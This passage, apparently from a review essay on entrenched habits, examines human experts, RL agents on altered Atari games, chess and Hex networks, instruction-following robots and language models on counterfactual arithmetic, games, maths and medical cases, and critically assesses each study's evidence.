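Kilov argues that experts' flexibility is mostly an illusion. His essay replies to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence uses a few general ideas to solve many different problems. Kilov thinks most human experts would fail that standard. They appear flexible because they have met so many variations of their usual problems, and they handle each one with a separate routine. He adds that difficult tasks allow fewer good responses, so a skill has to become more specialised as it improves. He compares a specialised skill to a corkscrew, which opens wine better than a pocketknife but is useless for almost anything else. He concludes that if this counts as intelligence in people, an AI system made of millions of specialised modules could count as generally intelligent too.

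Much of his evidence is about skills that don't carry over to other fields. Neurologists are poor at diagnosing heart patients, for instance, and radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. This supports the claim that expertise is narrow, but not that it makes people less flexible, because a neurologist might have been just as bad at cardiology without studying neurology.

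Kilov makes an important mistake about the chess experiments when he writes that less experienced players found the better solution that experts overlooked. In the data of Bilalić and colleagues, the weaker players who succeeded were solving the position without the smothered mate, which may explain his mistake. He also cites a 1990 experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which 10 of 12 chess players missed the shorter solutions. The two exceptions were a master and a grandmaster.

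This correction is compatible with the idea that expertise consists of stored patterns. Bilalić and colleagues think that grandmasters do better because they know more patterns and can distinguish them more finely. But the chess results contradict the inference that expertise is brittle because it consists of patterns. Within chess, the players who presumably knew the most patterns were the least likely to get stuck.

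The claim that experts have only separate routines is harder to defend. Kilov describes an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in which people read a story about an army that splits up to attack a fortress, then tried to work out how to destroy a tumour with several weak rays. Only 3 of 15 people found the solution when nobody told them the story was relevant. In other versions, when people received that hint, between 76% and 100% produced at least a partial solution. Kilov takes this as evidence that people are bad at analogies. But someone who can use a military story to solve a medical problem after a one-line hint must have understood the story in a fairly general way, and had mainly failed to see that it applied. Schunn and Anderson's *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* likewise found that research psychologists used many general skills to design and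 interpret experiments. Kilov is probably right that most of what experts know is specific to their field, but they also have some general skills they can use elsewhere.

### When entrenchment is most likely

The clearest warning sign is an old method that still gives acceptable results, as the long method for the water jugs, the smothered mate and the fire commanders' rule of thumb all did. People in this position see no sign that anything is wrong, and even when they deliberately search for a better method, they tend to return to the old one.

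However, feedback is not always enough, as the slow recovery in the letter searches showed. Fast work should also be riskier, because it leaves less time to overrule a habit, but none of these experiments varied speed alone.

Years of experience alone are a poor predictor of inflexibility. Bilalić and colleagues included a fifth, easier position in their second experiment, and every expert found the best move, though some players of average strength were trapped. Flexibility seems to depend on how hard the better solution is for the person to find, which is why more skill can make people more flexible within their field. Judging by the letter searches, uniform practice is probably a better predictor of inflexibility than long practice, but the evidence from working experts is mostly indirect.

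These conditions put a competent specialist with repetitive experience at greater risk than either a world-class player or someone whose work keeps changing. The prediction is less certain when the rules themselves change. The grandmasters' extra knowledge helped them because they were still playing the same game, and a new rule could make some of that knowledge wrong.

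## Agents trained for a single game or robot task

Unlike a person who falls back on an old habit, an agent with a fixed policy can't notice the mistake and think again. How it copes with a rule change therefore depends on which features of the old task it learned to rely on, and a high score on that task doesn't reveal them.

### A misleading cue in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each side scores when the other misses. The obvious way to return the ball is to move the paddle to the ball's height. An agent can also follow the opponent's paddle, because the computer-controlled opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, which makes its height a good guide to the ball's. As long as the opponent behaves like this, both strategies can earn about as much reward, so training does little to favor following the ball.

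In 2024 Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents rely on the opponent's paddle. The usual tools for inspecting a network would probably not have revealed this, because maps of the parts of the screen that influence a trained agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play.

A more direct test breaks the link between the opponent and the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Scores range from −21 to 21, and random play scores about −21. DQN, an algorithm known for learning many Atari games from the screen image alone, dropped from 19 to −15. PPO, another widely used algorithm, dropped from 18 to −15.

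The change hardly affects a player who watches the ball, because the ball moves as before and the best way to return it is the same. But an agent that finds the ball by watching the opponent faces a structural change, because that method no longer works. Two agents with the same score on the original game can therefore face very different changes when the experimenter alters a single rule.

### Easier versions of familiar games

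The Pong test is part of HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so Blüml and colleagues change the contents of the game's memory while it runs. In Pong, they found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the value is positive, meaning the ball is heading for the agent, their software holds the opponent still by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value. Other variations recolour objects, remove enemies or stop things from moving.

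Researchers tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Six of the algorithms learned from screen images: DQN, three later algorithms based on it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which spreads its training over many copies of a game. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. The agents using these six algorithms had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and were tested on the variations without further training. On average, every algorithm did much worse on the variations than on the originals.

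Most of these variations were easier than the original games. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and a collision with a car delays the chicken by several seconds. Crossing is trivial when all the cars are stopped, yet DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 in that variation.

To check that people also found the variations easy, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 participants online (the paper gives the number as 134 in one place). Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the experimenters recorded their scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Average scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a new maze.

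| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| River Raid: shooting restricted | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
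| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Raw scores are hard to compare because a variation can change how many points are on offer. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an agent that acts at random, $R$, from each player's score, $M$:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}.$$

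In Pong, this gives −85% for PPO, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people. The human figure is weak evidence of improvement because the participants scored so poorly that a gain of three points counts as 55%, and the margins of error for their two scores overlap heavily. The evidence from Freeway is much stronger, since people doubled their score and the margins of error are far apart.

In many of these results, the agents went from outscoring people on the original game to scoring below them on the variation. PPO scored higher than the average participant on 12 of the 15 original games but on only two of the variations, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. In Kangaroo, people who had been playing for half an hour scored far below PPO on the original game but far above it once the dangers were removed.

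However, the comparison with people is not quite fair. The people had 15 minutes to get used to each variation, whereas the agents couldn't learn anything during the test. The people also always played the variation last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. The study is good evidence that a beginner can play these variations. It doesn't show how quickly the agents would have recovered with further training, and the claim in the paper's title goes well beyond the evidence.

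### Colours, objects and goals

HackAtari also includes changes that affect only a game's appearance, and some were just as damaging. Colouring the player's boxer red in Boxing cut PPO's score from 99 to −1, and colouring the paddle and ball red in Breakout cut it from 391 to 4. So a large drop in the score of an agent that learns from images doesn't prove that the agent relied on a faulty rule like the one in Pong. The network may have failed to recognise what was on the screen.

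Some other agents in the study help to separate these explanations. Their software picked out the objects on the screen and discarded the rest of the image before the policy chose an action. One version, given simple masks marking where the objects were, scored 96 in Boxing with either colour and lost only 3 of its 259 points in Breakout. It also did fairly well in Pong, dropping from 19 to 12. But it fell from 33 to 0 in Freeway when the cars were stopped, and it scored 0 in the safe version of Kangaroo. Unfamiliar colours are unlikely to explain its failures in those two games.

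In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. She earns points for reaching the joey, but also for collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that trained agents put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. Because both earn points, you can't tell from the score which one an agent has learned to pursue. After the monkeys were removed, the six image-based algorithms scored between 0 and 81, even though the way to the joey was now safe.

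SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on the objects' properties, lost the least of any agent type, about 20% of their score on average. They lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people played. IMPALA did best among the image-based algorithms. Its average score on the variations was still above the level professional game testers had reached on the original games, but it lost more than half its score in ten of the 15 games.

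It isn't clear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its smoother updates and its way of collecting experience from many games at once may have helped, but they didn't test either idea. They also say it used a more complex network than the other algorithms, although an appendix describes PPO's network as the same type. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference between IMPALA and PPO.

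Some changes to Atari games do less damage. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) used the variations that the original designers had built into Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, such as invisible invaders or thicker traffic. Most of the 72 versions are meant to be harder for people than the basic game. Agents trained on the basic games sometimes did well on other versions without any practice, but the results were very uneven. Much of the variation came from how changes combined, so an agent's results on two separate changes were a poor guide to its result when both applied. Further training on a new version, with one-twentieth of the original amount of experience, usually gave better results than training from scratch with that same amount, though there was still plenty of room for improvement.

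### A chess network on unusual boards

In chess, researchers can test separately whether a system still follows the rules and whether it still plays well. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to imitate Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. The network is a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models. It learned from about 526 million positions, each paired with the move Stockfish chose. It chooses a move from a text description of the board without looking ahead, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

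Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed every position in which a side had more pieces of some type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. They tested the network on positions of the kind they had removed, on shuffled starting positions and on artificial boards with only the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to 15 white knights.

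| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Unusual puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
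| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The pieces move the same way in all these positions, so the positions test unfamiliar situations, not changed rules. The network clearly learned something general about how pieces move, since nine out of ten of its moves were legal even on the strangest boards. Its only illegal moves in the unusual puzzles were moves of pinned pieces, which have to stay put because they shield their own king. It made this mistake in four of the 342 positions that contained a pinned piece.

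Move quality is harder to judge. A disagreement with Stockfish means much less in the opening, where several moves may be equally good, than in a puzzle, where one move is clearly best and a good player should find it. The top-ten figure is even less informative in the opening, because neither the network nor Stockfish ever moved a pawn just one square from a shuffled starting position, which left at most 12 moves to choose from. Picking one of 12 at random would land in the top ten 83% of the time, so the network's 88.8% is only slightly better than chance.

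The same caution applies to the boards with knights and rooks. A side with a dozen extra knights has many ways to win, so some of the moves that differed from Stockfish's may have been good. Still, only 13.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten, compared with 92.9% in the unusual puzzles. The network had learned how knights move but apparently little about how to use so many of them.

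### New starting positions and a new goal

Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments of full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In standard chess it came third of six, just behind level 3. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting order of the pieces on the back row, it came fifth and beat only level 0.

On the website Lichess, however, the network's rating was about the same in both games, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. This is mostly because ratings depend on the opposition. Human players also lose their memorised openings when the pieces are shuffled, whereas Stockfish works out its moves as before. A system that loses some skill can therefore keep its rating if its opponents lose a similar amount. The two ratings also come from separate pools of players, and the network beat a slightly smaller share of the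 Chess960 pool (42.9%, compared with 48.5% in standard chess).

Horde is the only one of these tests with a new goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns, while White still wins by checkmate. About 96% of the network's moves were legal. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about one in five 40-move games would have no illegal moves.

The network came last in the Horde tournament and had a Lichess rating of 1178, better than only 8.4% of players. It won 31 of its 250 tournament games as White. Mészáros and colleagues credit it with 76 wins as Black, but their results table implies 45, with 76 being the total for both colours. It therefore did better as Black, the side with the new goal, even though it had no indication that the goal was different. This is probably because capturing pieces, which is usually good in ordinary chess, also suits Black's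 task, and not because the network worked out the new goal.

### Larger boards and reversed goals

In an earlier study, *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) compared changes in size and in goal more directly. They used Ludii, a system that describes hundreds of board games in a common format, and trained networks much like AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Their networks apply the same pattern detectors to every part of the board, so a network trained on a small board can run on a larger one.

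One of the games was Hex, in which players take turns placing stones and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. In Misère Hex, whoever connects their sides loses. The researchers trained a network on the standard 11×11 game and tested it on other versions, against opponents that had trained for 20 hours on the version being played. They then trained the network on the new version for 20 hours and tested it again.

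| New version | Games won without practice | Games won after 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 board | 30% | 71% |
| 13×13 board | 100% | 100% |
| 19×19 board | 100% | 100% |
| 11×11 board, Misère | 0% | 98% |

The perfect scores on larger boards partly reflect weak opponents, because games on a large board take longer and an opponent gets less training in 20 hours. Even so, the network's skill clearly carried over to the larger boards. When the board stayed the same and only the goal was reversed, the network lost every game.

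A score of zero doesn't prove that old training is useless. After retraining, the network won 98% of its Misère games against an opponent that had learned only Misère (last column). It had trained for twice as long as the opponent in total, but half of that time had gone into a game with the opposite goal. Presumably it could still use what it knew about which stones connect, once it had learned that connecting was bad.

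Retraining didn't always work. A network from the 19×19 board won only 3% of its Misère games after the same extra training. That network was already weak, having lost every game on smaller boards, so too much expertise doesn't explain the result. Networks from Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, also often did badly in standard Hex after retraining. The one from the 11×11 board won 6% of its games on a standard 11×11 board. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may be too different. They also suggest that the networks may have learned to expect the wrong results, because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex.

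### What search can repair

The Misère result is surprising because the network had a search program to help it choose moves. Before each move, the program tried out continuations 800 times using the correct rules of the new game, which might seem enough to reveal that connecting loses.

The reason is that this kind of search relies on the network to suggest which moves to examine and to estimate who is winning in positions where the search stops. It uses the rules to determine which moves are legal and who has won once a game is over. An 11×11 board has 121 cells, so early in the game most of the 800 attempts stop long before anyone has won or lost. The search then has to rely on the network's estimate, and a network trained on standard Hex will tend to rate an almost complete connection as almost won. By the time the game is close enough to its end for the search to correct that estimate,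 it may be too late to avoid losing.

A program with enough computing power to search every line of play to its end would need only the correct rules, because it could work backwards from the final results. Search can therefore easily handle the reversed rule in a single card trick, which ends once everyone has played. In longer games, the program also needs a way to evaluate unfinished positions. Stockfish's evaluation still works in Chess960, where the goal remains checkmate. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because one side has no king to checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports the different goal.

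Checking whether a move is legal is easier than finding a good one. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) paired small language models with an external checker on ordinary chess puzzles. One general model, RedPajama 3B, gave a legal move 19.3% of the time and the best move 1.2% of the time. With up to ten attempts and an explanation from the checker of why each rejected move was wrong, it gave at least one legal move 95.3% of the time but found a best move only 21.2% of the time. Ten attempts without the checker produced a legal move 50.8% of the time and a best move 2.0% of the time, so the feedback helped with both.

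The checker in this test enforced the rules and used a chess engine to reject legal moves that didn't improve the position. Even with that help, the model still had to come up with good moves itself, and it missed the best move in almost four out of five positions.

### Robots that repeat the task they practised

There was no way to tell the game-playing agents that the goal had changed. Robots controlled by vision-language-action models take a written instruction along with the camera images, so in principle a user can give them a new goal by changing the instruction, without retraining the model.

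Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested whether this works in practice. They started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Models usually train on demonstrations of these tasks before the test, and each scene tends to come with the same few tasks. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps the scene layouts but gives 50 different feasible instructions, such as picking up an object that was previously part of the background. Some tasks add objects that were absent from the training demonstrations.

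| Model | LIBERO tasks | LIBERO tasks, no instruction | New instructions | Did the practised task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed more than two-thirds of the standard tasks without any instruction. The scene alone was usually enough to identify the task it had practised there, so the model had little need for the instruction on the standard benchmark. The exception was a group of LIBERO tasks that share one scene and differ mainly in the instruction. Without an instruction, none of the models completed more than about 10% of those.

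When instructed to do a new task, all three models carried out the practised task far more often than the new one. This is stronger evidence of habit than a low score on the new task would be, because a robot that merely lacked the new skill would be unlikely to complete the old task so reliably.

Fang and colleagues also removed the practised task's object from a group of scenes and kept the new instructions the same. Average success rose from 20% to 40%. The old object had evidently been drawing the robots away from the new task, much as old targets distracted the people in the letter-search experiments. But the robots still failed 60% of the time without it, so interference from that object explained only some of the failures. A lack of skill probably explained some of the rest, since the robot touched the correct object in 64% of the trials but often failed after that.

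Their partial remedy is to compare what a model would do with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference. If $a_{\text{scene}}$ is the action predicted from the images alone and $a_{\text{both}}$ the action predicted from the images and the instruction, the robot carries out

$$a = a_{\text{scene}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{scene}}).$$

Setting $\omega$ to 1 gives the model's usual action, and a larger value gives the instruction more weight. The experiments with π0.5 used 1.5. The best version of the method, which trains a separate model to predict actions from images alone, raised π0.5's success on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. It also reduced how often the robot did the practised task instead, from 60.9% to 36.2%. Much larger values of $\omega$ made the robot's movements less accurate.

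The habit also appeared on a real robot arm. Researchers trained π0.5 to pick up cups from a row of three identical ones, with 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one for each of the others. When they asked for the left or right cup, the arm touched the correct one in only 20% and 30% of trials, respectively. All three tasks require nearly the same movement, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain why the arm reached for the wrong cup.

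Making the training slightly more varied helped. Adding a second demonstration of the left cup raised the robot's success on that task from one trial in ten to four, and adding the correction raised it to eight. Ten trials are too few for precise estimates. With no demonstrations of the left cup, the robot failed every time, with or without the correction.

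## Language models told that the rules have changed

The robots in LIBERO-CF received their new goals in writing but mostly repeated the task they had practised. Language models ought to do better, since they learn mainly from text. If the prompt states a new rule in full, a model only has to apply it, whereas it would have to discover an altered scientific law through experiments.

### Arithmetic in base 9

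In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four language models counterfactual variants of 11 familiar tasks, each with one condition changed. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Addition in base 9 works like ordinary addition, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 35 + 26 is 62 instead of 61.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood each new condition, using easier questions. For number bases, they asked which number comes next after a given one. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

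| Task and change | Familiar version | Altered version | Understanding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition: base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal: knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET: one matching rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Predicting a Python program's output: positions counted from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
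| Placing objects by compass directions: compass turned by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |

In the chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, but all pieces moved as usual. A knight can normally jump to the square f3 on the first move, but it can't from its new starting square. GPT-4 always identified where the knights and bishops started. Yet when it judged whether openings were legal, it did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, as half of the openings were legal.

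Misunderstanding the rule doesn't explain the base-9 result either. Adding two-digit numbers takes two column sums, and if GPT-4 had got each sum right 90% of the time, about 81% of its answers would have been right.

Familiarity explains GPT-4's low scores in base 9 much better than difficulty does. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8, which programmers often use, and only 23% in base 9, which they hardly ever use. The altered tasks may have been somewhat harder. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, but so do sums in base 8.

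GPT-4 also had more of the necessary skill than its first scores suggest. One worked example raised its base-8 score from 60% to 97%, and 16 examples raised its base-9 score from 39% to 88%. In base 11, however, one example cut its score from 57% to 26%, and it needed several more to exceed 57%.

On the compass task, GPT-4 scored higher than Google's PaLM-2 with the normal compass (98% to 84%) but far lower with the reversed one (9% to 91%). Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models' training data may have contained different conventions. On most tasks, though, the models that did better on the familiar version also did better on the altered one.

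These scores come from early 2023 models and are weak evidence of what late 2026 models can do. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they expected people would also do worse under time pressure and could succeed with enough time to think.

### Soccer shootouts with different scoring

The objection that the new version is harder is weaker when the task is simpler. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) had language models read the commentary on a soccer shootout, in which two teams take five shots each, and name the winner. In some versions, misses scored instead of hits, or the team with the lower total won. Others changed only surface details, such as awarding ice cream instead of points. Each model judged 100 matches under each set of rules.

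Twelve of the models were ordinary language models. The other two were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Rules | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 100% |
| Hits earn ice cream | 97% | 100% |
| Hits earn cars | 96% | 100% |
| Players shoot a net at a ball | 95% | 100% |
| Lowest total wins | 94% | 100% |
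| Misses score | 89% | 100% |
| Misses score, and players shoot a net at a ball | 89% | 100% |

A model that ignored either reversed rule would be right only on draws. Each shot had an even chance of going in, so about a quarter of matches were draws. The non-reasoning models averaged 89% and 94%, so they usually applied the new rule.

The 12 models also varied widely around their average. When the rules awarded points for misses, five of them were right at least 99% of the time, while Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48%. Gemma was also the weakest model under the ordinary rules, so the change widened its gap with the top models instead of reversing their order.

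Reversing the goal hurt performance less than reversing the scoring, which is a little surprising. This may be because "lowest total wins" changes only the last step, while "misses score" changes how to count every shot.

At least some models have closed the gap for rules this short and simple. The two reasoning models, both from 2025, judged a combined 1,400 matches without a mistake. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Albright and colleagues classify as a non-reasoning model, also made no mistakes, and two models are too few to show that training in reasoning explains their accuracy.

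Worked examples seemed to lower scores. When the prompt included three solved matches, the average across all models and rules fell from 95% to 82%. Part of this drop may have come from the choice of questions, which Albright and colleagues took from the half that the models had found hardest. That choice can't explain the reasoning models' results, because they had already answered all of those questions correctly. With examples, they scored 99% under the ordinary rules but 91% when misses scored.

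### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested surface changes instead, by disguising familiar games. In one version of tic-tac-toe, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

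| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Claiming a number is therefore the same as marking a square in tic-tac-toe, so the new game is an exact relabelling of the old one. Two other versions disguised tic-tac-toe more heavily. In one, every number was 5 higher and the winning total was 30. In the other, the players tried to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

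Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows how often each model chose a best move, leaving out positions where every move was equally good.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Numbers adding to 15 | Numbers adding to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
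| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95% | 100% | 99% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% | 99% | 70% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 89% | 79% | 84% |

The disguises made little difference to the three strongest models (the first three rows), but the river story caused large drops in two of the smaller ones. The results were similar in Nim, where players take stones from piles and whoever takes the last stone loses. Rada and Lisý disguised it, for example, as a game of dimming light bulbs, and the three strongest models still played perfectly or almost perfectly.

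The models may have coped by recognising tic-tac-toe and recalling how to play it. Summaries of their reasoning often mentioned the game. But when the numbers added up to 30, only 26% of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's summaries mentioned it, and the model still chose a best move 99% of the time. This is only moderate evidence that it was working out its moves, because it may sometimes have recognised the game without mentioning it.

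The disguises also made GPT-5.4 generate more text, which the scores don't reflect. It produced about 800 tokens (short pieces of text) per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and about 3,600 in the river story. With a tight limit on computation, the disguise might have lowered its score too.

These results and the shootouts leave out an important case, a task that needs planning and whose rules have changed. The shootouts changed the rules of a task that needs only counting, while the disguised games needed planning but kept their structure. A version of tic-tac-toe in which three in a row loses would test this case, and it is much closer to the reversed version of Hex, in which a trained network lost every game.

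Rada and Lisý also had the three strongest models play undisguised Connect Four. The models always beat an opponent that moved at random but won none of their 30 games against a search program of moderate strength. They usually lost early, after making six to 14 moves on average. Because they play this badly under the familiar rules, a poor result in a modified version of Connect Four would be very weak evidence of how they handle change.

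### Maths problems that need a new method

In the tests above, the prompt stated the rules of the game. Often, though, the change is just a detail of the problem, and the model has to notice that it matters. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making two slightly edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The simple edit changed the answer but not the method, while the hard edit made the old method fail.

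One of the original problems asks for the range of a function, meaning all the values that $y$ can take:

$$y = \frac{x^2+3x+2}{x+1}.$$

The top factors into $(x+1)(x+2)$, so the fraction simplifies to $y = x+2$. Since $x$ can't be −1, $y$ can be anything except 1. The simple edit changes the bottom to $x+2$. The same method then gives $y = x+1$, and $y$ can be anything except −1. (An illustration in the paper gives the missing values as −1 and −2, which are the values that $x$ can't take.)

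The hard edit changes the bottom to $x$. Now nothing cancels, and dividing gives

$$y = x + 3 + \frac{2}{x}.$$

The quantity $x + 2/x$ never falls between $-2\sqrt{2}$ and $2\sqrt{2}$, so $y$ can't take any value between about 0.17 and 5.83. GPT-4o still followed the old steps. It simplified the formula, checked what happens when $x$ is very large, ruled out the forbidden value of $x$ and answered that $y$ can be anything except 0.

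| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42% | 42% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 32% | 10% |

All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard edits than on the originals. But the hard edits were designed to require more advanced mathematics, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models were falling back on old habits.

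The wrong answers are better evidence. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by o1-mini and 20 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. After the hard edit, o1-mini failed 56 problems despite solving an easier version of each. If the 20 errors were typical of those failures, memorised methods or assumptions caused about 22 of them, or 8% of all the problems. That would be roughly half of o1-mini's 16-point drop, though 20 errors is a small sample.

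The habit was also inconsistent. In one problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The original asks for the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard edit puts them in a random speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit next to both of the others. The second speaker must then be the one in the middle, so the answer is a third as large, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts it was right half the time, and three of the ten wrong answers came from treating the problem as the original.

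Showing models the original problem and its solution helped nearly all of them with the simple edits. With the hard edits, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed but failed 24 it had previously solved. Huang and colleagues argue that the old solution misled it in some cases. That is plausible, but some answers would have changed anyway, because the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same problem.

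All the models in the table date from 2024. Claude 3 Opus came out about six months before o1-mini, and the gap between their scores shows how quickly such results go out of date.

### Medical cases with a misleading clue

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions designed to trigger the Einstellung effect with a familiar clue that points to the wrong answer. One patient takes blood thinners, which would normally raise suspicion of bleeding in the brain, but has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that bleeding was possible. In a question about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 answered that a special cuff, which does not exist, could measure blood pressure on the forehead.

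Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. Kim and colleagues used the models available in December 2024, so these scores don't show how the models of late 2026 compare with physicians.

It is also unclear how many of the models' errors came from the misleading clues. The questions have no matching versions without them, so a wrong answer could also come from a lack of knowledge or confusion about a bizarre case. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this by using questions that require only basic medical knowledge. Still, there were 20 questions out of 100 that most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20, about the same as on the whole test, so the questions that were hard for physicians weren't especially hard for the model.

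Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, supply the missing comparison with 5,383 pairs of cases. The first case in each pair is a typical patient. The second is nearly identical, but the decisive findings are replaced so that a different diagnosis is correct. Among the pairs where a model diagnoses the first patient correctly, Chen and colleagues measure how often it gives the second patient the same diagnosis. Like counting how often a robot did its practised task, this measure separates returns to the old answer from other mistakes.

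Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and agents, and found that leading models diagnosed the typical patients accurately but were highly prone to repeating the diagnosis when it no longer applied. In about 35% of GPT-5's errors, it ignored the decisive symptom completely. In another 43% it mentioned the symptom but didn't analyse it enough, and in 22% it explained the symptom away. (Chen and colleagues describe the last two figures as shares of the remaining errors, but the three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors.)

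Mistakes in the altered cases probably don't explain much of this. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and judged 96% of them valid. Chen and colleagues also kept a pair only if at least two of three models, including GPT-5, agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Agreeing with a proposed diagnosis is easier than coming up with it, much as GPT-4 was better at saying where the knights stood than at working out which moves they could make.

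## Coding agents in unfamiliar programming languages

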